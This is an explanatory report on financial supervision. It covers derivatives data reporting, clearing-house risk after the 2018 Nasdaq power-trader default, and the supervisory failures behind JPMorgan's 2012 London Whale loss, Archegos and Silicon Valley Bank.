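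The improvement is real, but it looks larger than it is because it is measured from mid-2024, when firms were still adjusting to the new rules. Missing valuations have been harder to fix. They peaked at more than 25% in the spring of 2025 and were still around 10% at the end of the year. This is a serious gap, because a contract's notional value doesn't show which side currently owes money, or how much.

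Some of the progress came from supervisors contacting firms about specific errors. In one round, national regulators contacted 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. Fines played little part, as EU regulators imposed only two penalties for bad derivatives reporting in 2024, one of them a €90,000 fine.

European supervisors can now use the data in ways that O'Malia's colleagues could not. During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, some of them monitored it almost daily. When US regional banks got into trouble in 2023, supervisors searched it for firms in their own countries that might be exposed.

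ESMA has also used the data to estimate losses itself. Its staff studied funds that hold British government bonds and interest rate swaps to match future pension payments. From the details of each swap, they calculated what it would be worth after a jump in interest rates and how much variation margin the fund would have to pay. They combined this with data on the funds' borrowing and assets to judge whether the funds could cope.

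This is understanding in the full sense, because ESMA calculated the losses instead of asking the funds for them. The same method would work for a bank's swaps, but it would be less useful for the bank as a whole, because a loss on a swap may offset a gain on a loan or bond, which derivatives reports don't include. The European Central Bank uses the data to compare banks and study their connections to other firms, but it still considers poor data quality a significant obstacle.

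### When the clearing house becomes the risk

The most obvious objection to central clearing is that it moves risk into a few clearing houses, which supervisors must then understand. If a large clearing house fails, every big bank loses money at the same time, whereas a bank's failure causes losses for its own trading partners. A large clearing house is also hard to replace.

Clearing also tends to concentrate in one clearing house, because netting works best when all trades are in the same place. In the earlier example, suppose C's $80 debt to A is at a second clearing house. The first could now lose up to $100 if A fails, instead of $20, because it can't offset the $80. A has to post more margin in total, so it has a reason to clear all its trades where everyone else does.

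The market for yen swaps is unusual because two clearing houses compete closely for it. Even there, LCH cleared 59.7% of one major type of swap in early 2026, and its Japanese rival cleared the other 40.3%, according to Clarus' *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share*.

A clearing house is simpler than a bank. It holds matching contracts, values them every day, and makes no loans to property developers. Supervisors also have only a handful of large ones to study. They most need to know whether a clearing house could sell a failed member's positions for roughly the price it expects, and they may not find out until it has to sell them.

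### The power trader at Nasdaq

In September 2018, a default much smaller than Lehman's caused more trouble for a clearing house. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded with his own money, had bet that electricity prices in the Nordic countries and Germany would move closer together, using exchange-traded futures cleared at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. On September 10, changes in the weather forecast and in German policy on carbon emissions pushed the two prices apart. According to FIA's *Deconstructing default*, the gap widened by 17 times its average movement in earlier trading sessions. Aas could not meet a margin call, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

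Nasdaq then had to sell his position. It invited only four of the market's 166 members to bid, because it wanted members who could take on a large part of the position and feared that a public sale would move prices further, as it explained in Nasdaq's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided:

| Source of money, in order | Available | Used |
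|---|---|---|
| Aas's collateral | Not public | All of it |
| Nasdaq's own capital | €7 million | €7 million |
| Default fund for commodities | €166 million | €107 million |
| More Nasdaq capital and a fund shared across its markets | Not needed | None |

The other members therefore covered about 94% of the loss from the trader's bet and had to refill the fund within days. Any member who failed to pay by the following Monday could also be in default, according to Reuters reporters Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default*.

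The BIS article traces the loss to the way Nasdaq calculated margin. Nasdaq started with the largest two-day price movements of the previous year and added a buffer. It then gave Aas a 50% discount because it assumed Nordic and German prices would keep moving together. But he was betting on the difference between those prices, so the discount reduced his margin against the event that could ruin him. Nasdaq also required no extra margin for the size of his position, although he held a large share of a shrinking market and few other traders could take it over. Lehman's swaps were much easier to sell because they were a small part of a huge market and fairly well balanced.

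Nasdaq had noticed that risk was rising. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that Nasdaq raised the default fund from €74 million to €133 million in June, and to €166 million on September 1, ten days before the default. Without those increases, the fund and Nasdaq's first €7 million would have fallen €33 million short of covering the loss, and Nasdaq would have needed the later layers of protection. The larger fund protected the clearing house but spread the cost of the risk across all the members. A higher margin requirement for Aas would have made him bear more of that cost and might have persuaded him to make a smaller bet.

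Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, began to investigate Nasdaq's risk management in December 2018, three months after the default. Its *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) reported deficiencies in the margin calculations and the size of the default fund, but Finansinspektionen closed the case because Nasdaq had a plan to fix them. It separately fined Nasdaq 300 million Swedish kronor for other failings, including setting too low a standard for its members' financial and operational capacity (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). An appeal court later reduced the fine to 250 million.

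The fine also covered an error in Nasdaq's margin system, but Finansinspektionen said it had not established a connection between the error and the loss. The appeal court, Kammarrätten, linked the error to margin that was insufficient on November 26, 2018, more than two months after Aas defaulted.

The case involved exchange-traded futures, not the private contracts that the G20 wanted to move into clearing houses, and €114 million is a small sum for a large bank. But it shows that a clearing house can misjudge a concentrated position and leave firms that had nothing to do with it to cover the loss.

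### How well clearing houses withstand stress

Supporters of clearing can point to ESMA's stress tests of clearing houses. In one scenario of the 2020 test, according to Markets Media, two groups of members defaulted at each clearing house while market prices moved sharply. In another, the same two groups defaulted at every clearing house in the EU at once. The second scenario is especially useful because large banks belong to several clearing houses, and no clearing house can see a member's positions at the others. The Fed's stress test of banks does not follow a default across the financial system in this way.

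ESMA's fifth stress test, in 2024, found the 16 clearing houses it covered resilient overall. It also found that some needed to manage concentrated positions better, according to XM's *Clearing houses pass EU stress test that highlights LSEG, ICE dominance*. These gaps were mainly in commodity derivatives, according to PostTrade 360, so the weakness behind the Nasdaq loss remained six years later.

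Clearing houses also kept working in March 2020, when the start of the pandemic caused violent price swings. This is better evidence than a hypothetical scenario. But clearing houses protected themselves by demanding much more margin, and their members had to find the cash when it was hardest to get. If members sell bonds to raise it, prices fall further, so margin calls can make a panic worse even when the clearing house itself is safe.

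ESMA began its sixth stress test of clearing houses in April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA announces sixth stress test exercise for CCPs* (2026) says it covers all authorised EU clearing houses and two in Britain. ESMA (2026) has paused the part that checks whether clearing houses would have enough cash. It will instead examine what happens when losses are so extreme that a clearing house has to use its recovery plan, and how much of the cost would fall on its members and others.

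## Trading losses at JPMorgan in 2012 and Archegos in 2021

JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. In 2021, the investment firm Archegos collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. Both losses built up after Dodd-Frank became law, at banks that supervisors watched closely. JPMorgan held all its positions within one banking group, and its examiners had several chances to find them. Archegos spread its positions across several banks, so each bank saw only its own share.

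### JPMorgan's credit portfolio

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out. It put most of this money into safe securities but also traded credit derivatives, which pay out when companies default. The bank described these trades as protection against losses on its loans and investments. The trades became so large that the press called the London trader behind them the "London Whale".

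The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced the loss in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The inspectors general of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury then investigated the supervisors. The Fed inspector general's report, *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), focuses on the New York Fed, which supervised the whole group. The Treasury inspector general's report, *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014), covers the OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank.

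The investment office set up the credit portfolio in 2007, and by the end of 2009 the portfolio had earned $1 billion, helped by the bankruptcy of General Motors. Managers then decided that the bank needed less protection and shrank the portfolio. Its net notional value grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion by the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. JPMorgan's position in one type of contract made up more than half of the market.

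The portfolio also made JPMorgan about $400 million in late 2011, when American Airlines went bankrupt. If the airline had failed three weeks later, the contracts would have expired and the bank would have missed the profit. Senior risk managers told the Senate that they had not known about the trades.

In early 2012, managers wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders could have done this by selling their positions, but they kept the protection they had bought on some companies and sold protection on others, hoping the two would offset each other.

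Suppose a bank buys five-year protection on $10 billion of risky companies' debt and sells five-year protection on $50 billion of safer companies' debt. If the economy improves, both kinds of protection become cheaper. If the annual price of protection on the risky companies falls by 0.5 percentage points, the protection the bank bought loses about $250 million in value. If the price for the safer companies falls by 0.1 points, the bank gains the same amount on the protection it sold and breaks even. But if the price for the safer companies falls by only 0.04 points, the bank gains just $100 million, so it loses $150 million overall and still has $60 billion of contracts to get rid of.

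JPMorgan's contracts were more complicated, but its offset failed in much the same way. The Treasury OIG reports that the bank's investment office responded to its losses by doubling the positions twice. By then, the portfolio no longer protected the bank against defaults and would lose money if companies' credit got worse. A capital rule had encouraged the traders to take more risk, because they expected more contracts to lower the bank's risk-weighted assets.

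### A new model and 330 breaches

In January 2012, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit for value-at-risk, its estimate of the loss on a bad trading day. The bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, it gave the investment office a new model, which cut the office's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million even though the portfolio had not become any safer.

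JPMorgan's own investigation later found that staff had run the model by copying figures from one spreadsheet to another, and that one formula was wrong. It divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum, so the rate appears half as volatile as it is. The bank returned to the old model in May.

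The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. It also found that in late February another of the bank's models had estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. A risk manager dismissed this estimate as garbage. The estimate came so close to the final loss partly by luck, but if the bank had taken it seriously, it would have had more than a month to investigate before the trades became public.

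### What JPMorgan did not tell its examiners

Examiners did not have a full picture of the portfolio, partly because the bank did not give them one. According to the Senate subcommittee, the investment office told the OCC in late January that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the portfolio tripled in the first quarter. From January to April, the bank also left the office's results out of monthly reports to the OCC.

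Even complete reports would have understated the losses, because the traders had valued their contracts favourably. JPMorgan later increased its reported first-quarter loss on the contracts by $660 million before tax. On April 13, a week after the press first wrote about the trades, the bank's chief financial officer told investors that the positions were fully transparent to regulators, but the subcommittee found that regulators had not been receiving regular data on them.

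The OCC concluded in its own review that managers in the investment office had not been forthcoming about their strategy. It fined the bank $300 million. The Federal Reserve fined it another $200 million, partly because JPMorgan had not properly told its board or the Fed about risk-management weaknesses that its managers had already identified. In January 2013, the Fed had ordered the bank to fix these weaknesses, and it lifted the order in June 2019 (Federal Reserve 2019).

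### What the examiners had and did not pursue

By 2010, the OCC knew enough to ask questions about JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. In July of that year, it examined the office's investments and formally told the bank to adopt the risk management policies it lacked. The bank's response was unsatisfactory, but the OCC did not address it or check whether the bank had complied. Examiners also had concerns about the office's internal auditors but did not plan to revisit those concerns until 2012.

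The OCC also had bank reports that showed the portfolio's risk increasing. The Treasury OIG found that examiners did not ask for explanations of the unprecedented profits in 2011 or the losses in early 2012. According to the Senate subcommittee, the bank told the OCC that it had exceeded its value-at-risk limit and was bringing in a new model. Examiners did not investigate why the new model's figure was so much lower, and did not notice that the monthly reports had stopped including the Chief Investment Office's results.

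One reason was that the OCC concentrated on the office's main investment portfolio, which had grown from $70 billion to $350 billion after 2008. This was sensible given the information it had, since the credit portfolio's notional value was only $4 billion at the start of 2011. But a small derivatives portfolio can grow far more quickly than a bond portfolio, because adding to it takes very little cash.

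The New York Fed had been suspicious of the office even earlier. It planned a review of the office's trading in 2008, a Fed team recommended a full examination in 2009, and the New York Fed planned an examination of the office's risk management in 2010. None of the three took place. During the crisis, JPMorgan seemed healthier than other large banks, so its supervisors found it hard to argue for more staff.

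In 2011, the New York Fed reorganised its supervision and replaced nearly the whole JPMorgan team. The two members who stayed had not worked on the investment office's governance or market risk. The new team had about six weeks to take over. A senior OCC examiner told the Federal Reserve OIG that getting to know the bank had taken about 18 months, even after joining a team that already knew it well.

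The New York Fed could have passed its suspicions to the OCC, as expected under the Fed's own guidance, but the inspector general found no evidence that it did. Staff described the two teams' relationship as tense. The OCC once turned away New York Fed examiners who tried to join its examination of the investment office. JPMorgan made this division worse by trading through its main bank, which the OCC supervised, and moving the positions at the end of each month to a subsidiary that the Fed supervised. OCC examiners did not know whether the Fed reviewed the transfers. The SEC and the New York Fed had similarly failed to share what they knew about Lehman.

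The inspectors general disagree somewhat about how much better supervision would have achieved. The Treasury's inspector general thinks a stronger and quicker response from the OCC might have limited the loss. The Fed's inspector general says nobody can predict whether the missing examinations would have found the weaknesses. That caution is reasonable for 2008 and 2009, when the portfolio was making money and its largest growth was still to come. It is less convincing for 2010, because the OCC found a serious weakness in the office's risk management that year and only had to follow it up.

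### The stress test and the missing examination

The new New York Fed team spent much of its first winter on the Fed's annual review of large banks' capital, which includes the stress test. Staff told the inspector general that the review took a lot of work, and some described a tension between such projects and supervising an individual bank. They also defended the time spent on it, because the test showed that JPMorgan could absorb about four and a half times the loss it eventually suffered. That would be roughly $28 billion.

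This defence is fair with regard to the bank's solvency. But the test used balance sheets from the end of September 2011, so it could not include contracts that the traders added in 2012. In March 2012, the Fed allowed JPMorgan's plan to buy back up to $15 billion of its shares. About three weeks later, Fed staff learned from news reports how large the investment office's trades were.

A yearly stress test therefore gives supervisors little protection against a portfolio that triples in a quarter. Someone would need to read the bank's trading reports between tests, and in this case many of the people who could have done so were working on the stress test.

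### How a total return swap works

Archegos managed the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It placed very large bets on the share prices of a few companies, mostly through total return swaps rather than by buying the shares. In a total return swap, a bank passes on an asset's gains and losses to a client for a fee.

Suppose Archegos wants to bet on a million shares that cost $100 each. It signs a swap with a bank and hands over $10 million as margin. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. If the price rises to $110, the bank owes Archegos $10 million, which the bank covers with the gain on its shares. If the price falls to $70, Archegos owes the bank $30 million. If Archegos cannot pay, the bank takes the $10 million of margin, sells the shares at $70 and loses $20 million.

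The bank has little direct interest in whether the shares go up or down, but it depends on its client's ability to pay when they fall. The bank can easily misjudge that ability if the client has made the same bet with other banks. Suppose Archegos signs this swap with five banks, and investors normally trade two million of the company's shares a day. Each bank may think it could sell its million shares within a day or so. But together the banks have five million to sell, so the price will probably fall much further than any of them expected, and whichever bank sells last will lose the most.

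An investor with more than 5% of a company's voting shares must normally disclose the stake publicly, but Archegos did not have to because the banks owned the shares. The banks could ask Archegos what it held elsewhere, but it misled them about its size and how easily it could sell its positions. A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

### Credit Suisse's warnings

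The way Credit Suisse calculated margin also made Archegos more dangerous. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in Britain, found that part of the portfolio had "static" margin, so its leverage changed over time. In the example above, the $10 million of margin starts as 10% of the position. If the shares double to $200, the same $10 million is 5%. Archegos has also gained $100 million, which it can withdraw and use for more swaps. If the shares then fall by 30%, Archegos owes the bank $60 million, and the bank still has only $10 million of margin.

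Credit Suisse made this problem worse by returning $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the last days before the collapse, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. In late March 2021, several of Archegos's main shares fell in price, and it could not meet its banks' demands for more margin. Archegos told the banks how large its combined positions were only at that point.

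The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) investigated Credit Suisse's Archegos loss for the bank's board, conducting more than 80 interviews. It put the loss at about $5.5 billion. The firm blamed a "fundamental failure of management and controls" but found no fraud or illegal conduct at the bank, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021).

Credit Suisse could see that it had a problem without knowing about the other banks. Its systems had identified the risks, and Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's limits. Bloomberg quotes the law firm's finding that the bank's staff "systematically ignored" the risks. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* describes a deliberate reduction in margin and two managers who each believed that the other was running the business. *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos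 loss* (Hetzner, 2021) notes that senior managers did not know about the exposure until Archegos collapsed.

FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, later reported that Credit Suisse's Archegos position had reached $24 billion. This was four times the bank's next-largest position with a hedge fund and more than half of its equity. Credit Suisse had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020, so its loss equaled more than 250 years of that income.

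### The losses at each bank

The banks' results show how unevenly the losses fell:

| Bank | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $0.9 billion |
| UBS | $0.9 billion |

Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank also had large positions but avoided significant losses, mostly because they sold quickly. Some of the banks had discussed selling gradually so that prices would fall less. But each bank could do better by selling before the others, and several soon did. Supervisors who had seen all the positions in advance could have asked the banks to collect more margin while prices were still high. After prices fell, anything that helped one bank get out early was likely to hurt another.

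### What regulators could have seen

No US regulator had a complete database of these swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms to report them, but the SEC, which regulates swaps on individual shares, had not yet put that requirement into effect. Archegos was a family office, a firm that manages one family's money, and the law exempts family offices from many rules for investment advisers. It therefore did not file the reports that hedge funds send to the SEC, so it was also missing from the Office of Financial Research's figures.

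Regulators in Europe had more information. Credit Suisse's US staff negotiated and monitored the Archegos swaps, but the bank booked them in its British subsidiaries, as the PRA notes. Firms in Britain and the European Union had reported derivatives to trade repositories since 2014, and ESMA later used such reports to study how Archegos had built up its positions. A regulator could probably have found at least part of the problem beforehand, but only with access to other countries' data and a reason to look for an obscure family office among millions of contracts.

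US rules require swap dealers such as Credit Suisse to file quarterly risk reports with regulators after their directors or chief executive have reviewed them, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in the trade magazine Risk. The article points out that the law firm's report does not mention these filings, and that it is unclear who at Credit Suisse was responsible for them. If the filings included the breached limits, regulators had the same kind of evidence about Credit Suisse that the OCC had about JPMorgan; otherwise, the bank's reports to regulators were as incomplete as its internal controls.

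The PRA fined Credit Suisse £87 million in 2023, and the Fed fined it $268.5 million. UBS had bought the bank by then, so the fines fell to UBS.

### Reporting rules since Archegos

In November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos collapsed, firms began reporting swaps on individual shares to US trade repositories. The SEC can now look up one investor's swaps with several dealers, which would have been the most useful thing to know about Archegos. Since February 2022, the repositories have also published some details of each trade, but without the parties' names, so banks still cannot look up an investor's swaps with other dealers.

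In December 2021, the SEC proposed requiring any investor with a very large swap position linked to one company to report it publicly by the next business day, which would have informed the banks as well. For swaps on shares, the proposed threshold began at $300 million, and Archegos's largest positions were many times that size. Investment firms objected that rivals would copy their trades or bet against them. That risk is real, but the SEC could have reduced it by showing the positions only to regulators and the investor's banks. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

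Other changes leave out investors like Archegos. In 2023, the SEC shortened the deadline for disclosing a large stake in a company, but it did not treat ordinary cash-settled swaps as shares. It also began requiring large hedge funds to report events such as a missed margin call within 72 hours, but family offices like Archegos would normally be exempt.

In December 2021, the Fed told banks to get better information about the investment funds they deal with and to be careful with clients who refuse to provide it. Neither this guidance nor the Fed's exploratory hedge fund scenarios help much if a client lies or a bank ignores its own limits, as Credit Suisse did. A supervisor has to check that the bank raises its margin when a client exceeds a limit.

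By 2026, then, US regulators could see more of a client's positions across banks than in 2021, but the banks themselves had gained little.

### Capital and the two losses

Both banks absorbed their losses without public money. JPMorgan's $6.2 billion loss was about 4% of its tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1. The bank still earned $21.3 billion in 2012, 12% more than the year before, so the loss reduced its profit but not its capital.

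Credit Suisse was hurt more, losing about one-seventh of its CET1 capital, equivalent to 86 cents for the small bank. Its CET1 ratio fell from 12.9% at the end of 2020 to 12.2% three months later, and in April it raised about $2 billion from investors. The bank survived Archegos, but the losses added to the doubts about its management that preceded its failure in 2023.

Capital worked as a limit in both cases, but this depended partly on how large the positions happened to be when they went wrong. Credit Suisse lost a little under a quarter of its $24 billion Archegos position. If share prices had fallen further before the bank could sell and it had lost half, the loss would have been $12 billion, nearly a third of its CET1 capital. The people who set the bank's capital requirement had not accounted for such a position because they did not know it existed.

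## Silicon Valley Bank and the cuts to examination

Archegos hid its positions from its banks, but the losses that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) were in its published accounts. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, had 31 unresolved findings against it at the time.

Since 2025, the Fed has changed what its examiners look for and planned large cuts to its supervisory staff. Bowman, who now runs supervision, wants examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of procedures. Barr, who had the job when SVB failed, thinks the Fed is losing an ability it took a decade to build.

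### How safe bonds sank a bank

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. These clients had plenty of cash during the boom of 2020 and 2021. SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The FDIC generally insures deposits only up to $250,000 per customer. By the end of 2022, about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

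SVB spent much of the money on US government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. Its securities holdings rose from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. These securities carried little risk of default, but many paid a fixed rate for years, so their value depended on interest rates.

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5% a year. If new bonds soon yield 4.5%, the old one will sell for only about $76. The bank will still get its $100 back if it holds the bond for ten years, but it can only do that if its depositors don't withdraw too much of their money.

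As the Fed's policy rate rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, SVB's unrealised losses, the amount it would lose by selling its securities at market prices, grew from $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later. SVB had classified most of the securities as "held to maturity", so it could leave their losses out of its reported capital. The losses on these securities alone came to $15.2 billion, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion of capital.

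At the same time, venture funding was falling and clients were spending their cash. SVB's deposits fell from about $200 billion in March 2022 to $166 billion a year later. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Clients, many of them connected through the same venture funds, began to discuss its solvency on social media. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for another $100 billion the next morning, which together made up about 85% of the bank's deposits.

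In 2008, Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual $19 billion over 16 days, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of SVB.

SVB could have borrowed from the Fed against its bonds, but it had pledged little collateral there, had not tested the process in 2022, and could not move its securities quickly enough. The Fed thinks better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but might have made its failure more orderly. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, largely because the authorities decided to protect uninsured depositors too.

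SVB's parent company had a CET1 ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, far above its requirement of 7%. But the rules let the bank count capital it had in effect already lost.

### Changing the model instead of the balance sheet

SVB measured this danger by estimating how much a change in interest rates would alter the value of everything it owned minus everything it owed. The estimate had exceeded the bank's own limit on and off since 2017.

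The measure depends heavily on how long a bank assumes its depositors will stay. Suppose a rise in interest rates cuts the value of the bank's bonds by $10. Its low-interest deposits become more valuable, because replacing them would now cost more. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for two years, this benefit might be $4, leaving a loss of $6. If it assumes four years, the benefit might be $8 and the loss $2.

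In April 2022, SVB changed its risk model to assume that depositors would keep their money at the bank longer. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company) calls the change poorly supported, since many of the deposits were new and higher interest rates give customers a reason to move their money. The model then showed less risk for a while, although SVB had not sold any bonds to reduce that risk.

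The bank was also removing its hedges against rising rates. Managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce the bank's income. They began taking profits on the hedges in March 2022 and had removed the last by July.

SVB treated its liquidity tests in much the same way. From July 2022, new rules required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, as estimated by its own model. By the end of August, it was about $18 billion short. In October, it changed two of the model's assumptions, which cut the estimated need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors knew about these changes and planned to assess them in 2023.

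### What supervisors knew

The Fed published its review, which Barr directed, in April 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued a preliminary review the same month, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The Fed's inspector general reported in September.

Examiners rate banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) overall and on six subjects, including management, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also issue formal findings, which a bank must fix. The table combines the accounts of the Federal Reserve and its inspector general:

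| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits were concentrated and could leave at short notice | Issued a finding but kept the liquidity rating at 1 |
| 2020 to 2022 | SVB was exceeding its limit on long-term interest rate risk | Gave advice, with no formal finding on interest rate risk until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | SVB's liquidity planning had basic weaknesses | Issued six findings but postponed a downgrade |
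| June 2022 | Unrealised losses were among the highest of any bank, relative to capital | Put the parent company on a watch list |
| August 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Cut the overall rating from 2 to 3 and liquidity from 1 to 2 |
| November 2022 | SVB's interest rate model was unreliable | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110% of capital by the previous autumn | Briefed the Fed's governors |

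The August 2022 downgrade was SVB's first since at least 2017. It led supervisors to start writing an enforcement agreement, which they were still drafting when the bank failed more than seven months later. The bank's ratings for liquidity and market risk were still 2, or satisfactory.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, but most had little to do with its failure. At least 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rate risk.

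### The stress test SVB never took

After Dodd-Frank, the Fed's annual stress test covered banks with at least $50 billion of assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold for stricter rules to $250 billion but let the Fed apply them to banks above $100 billion. In 2019, the Fed decided to test most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion only every other year. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, and because the Fed gave newly covered banks time to prepare, SVB's first test would have been in 2024. The Fed calculates that the first test would have been in 2020 under the old rules.

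An earlier stress test would probably not have exposed the problem. In the 2022 scenario, interest rates on government bonds fell to very low levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. SVB's bonds would therefore have gained value. The Fed added an exploratory scenario in 2023, but that year's market shock applied only to the big trading banks, according to the newsletter bankregblog, and would not have covered SVB. The test also measures capital and does not simulate a run.

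The old rules would also have required SVB to run its own stress tests. These might have helped, but the managers who would have approved the scenarios were worried about falling rates, so the tests might not have covered a rise.

Other parts of the old rules might have mattered more. SVB's parent would have had to subtract losses on the securities it was willing to sell from its capital, which would have cut its CET1 ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. It would also have had to meet a standard liquidity requirement, which it would have missed by about $8 billion in December 2022. Neither change would have covered a run of $142 billion, but either might have pushed the bank to fix its balance sheet sooner.

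Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. In his view, SVB's ordinary regulatory reports made it obvious, without a stress test, that the bank was probably insolvent at market prices. He said this after the failure, when it was easier to know which figures mattered, but the Fed's own surveillance staff had identified the same problem nine months before the run.

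The law had a clearer effect on examination. The Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion to match the law. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years, during which the bank doubled in size.

### Whether supervisors missed the danger or failed to act

One explanation for the Fed's failure is that supervisors did not realise how quickly a bank like SVB could collapse. SVB's liquidity rating supports this. Examiners took reassurance from the bank's large bond holdings and from a standard measure that counted most of its deposits as stable. The measure excluded some kinds of deposits, but it treated a start-up's $50 million deposit the same as a household's savings account. In August 2022, examiners still described the bank's liquidity buffer as sufficient.

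The Fed's liquidity experts were more sceptical, but they did not foresee the run either. In early 2023, they questioned SVB's assumption that many withdrawals in a crisis would come only after the first 30 days. The worst case in the calculations added $27 billion to the first month's withdrawals, but depositors took far more than that in a day. *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, acknowledges that the Fed had not considered a sudden, extreme outflow of deposits in its surveillance.

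There is also strong evidence that supervisors saw serious problems and did not act on them. The examiners who took over supervision of SVB in 2021 considered giving it a low governance rating that autumn. But they and their colleagues in Washington decided they needed more evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and postponed the ratings by six months. Staff also told SVB in 2021 to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

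Examiners also discussed a full examination of SVB's interest rate risk in 2022 but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. When the bank failed its own 30-day liquidity test in the summer of 2022, they accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational". The Fed's review concluded that the shortfall appeared to break a regulation and that supervisors should have ordered the bank to raise more cash immediately.

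Both explanations are partly right, because different people knew different things. Surveillance staff in Washington knew how large the losses were, while examiners in San Francisco knew that the deposits were concentrated and the managers were weak. SVB could survive the losses as long as its depositors stayed, but the losses gave them a good reason to leave. The reviews do not describe anyone who put these facts together and treated the combination as urgent.

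Supervisors could have acted without foreseeing a one-day run. SVB would also have been in danger if its depositors had left over several months, because it would have had to sell more bonds at a loss. The Fed's inaction is therefore harder to excuse than its failure to predict the speed of the run. But a supervisor who expects deposits to leave slowly may think it acceptable to spend seven months on an enforcement agreement.

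Delay also made the problem more expensive to fix. When examiners postponed the downgrade in late 2021, SVB's unrealised losses were less than a tenth of what they would be a year later, and it still had its hedges. A downgrade then would have put pressure on managers while they could still reduce the risk cheaply, though it might not have made them keep the hedges, since the examiners' main concerns were liquidity and governance.

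The official reviews disagree about why supervisors waited. In interviews for Barr's review at the Fed, staff described pressure from policymakers after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general did not blame this change in culture and was more critical of the staff. Barr's review was partly a judgment on his predecessor's policies, so the inspector general's view is a useful check on it. But the reviews agree that staff wanted more evidence before downgrading the bank.

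### What examiners spent their time on

While SVB was below the threshold for large-bank supervision, the Fed planned the bank's examinations partly with a formula for matching examiners' hours to risk. The formula was developed for banks with less than $10 billion of assets. For 2019, it recommended 3,920 hours on SVB's loans and 50 on its liquidity. Examiners spent more hours in total than the formula recommended, but some told the inspector general that they felt bound by it.

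Supervisors' hours on SVB fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while its assets rose from almost $70 billion to more than $100 billion. When the pandemic began, the Fed classified SVB as low risk because its technology clients were doing well, and cancelled five planned examinations. This made sense if the danger was widespread defaults on loans to hotels and restaurants, but SVB was taking in the deposits that customers later withdrew.

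The inspector general's findings support part of Bowman's argument. Large-bank examiners tended to focus on risk management and processes, and they should have looked more closely at how rising rates were affecting SVB's securities. The small number of findings on interest rate risk also supports this part of her argument. The examiners spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, so they did not lack time that year.

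The earlier team, by contrast, concentrated on financial results. It saw weaknesses in SVB's risk management but kept rating its managers satisfactory because the bank was profitable and appeared to have plenty of cash. Examiners who work this way can miss a risk that has not yet caused a loss, although a focus on procedures can also lead them to overlook losses that are already large.

### The new instructions to examiners

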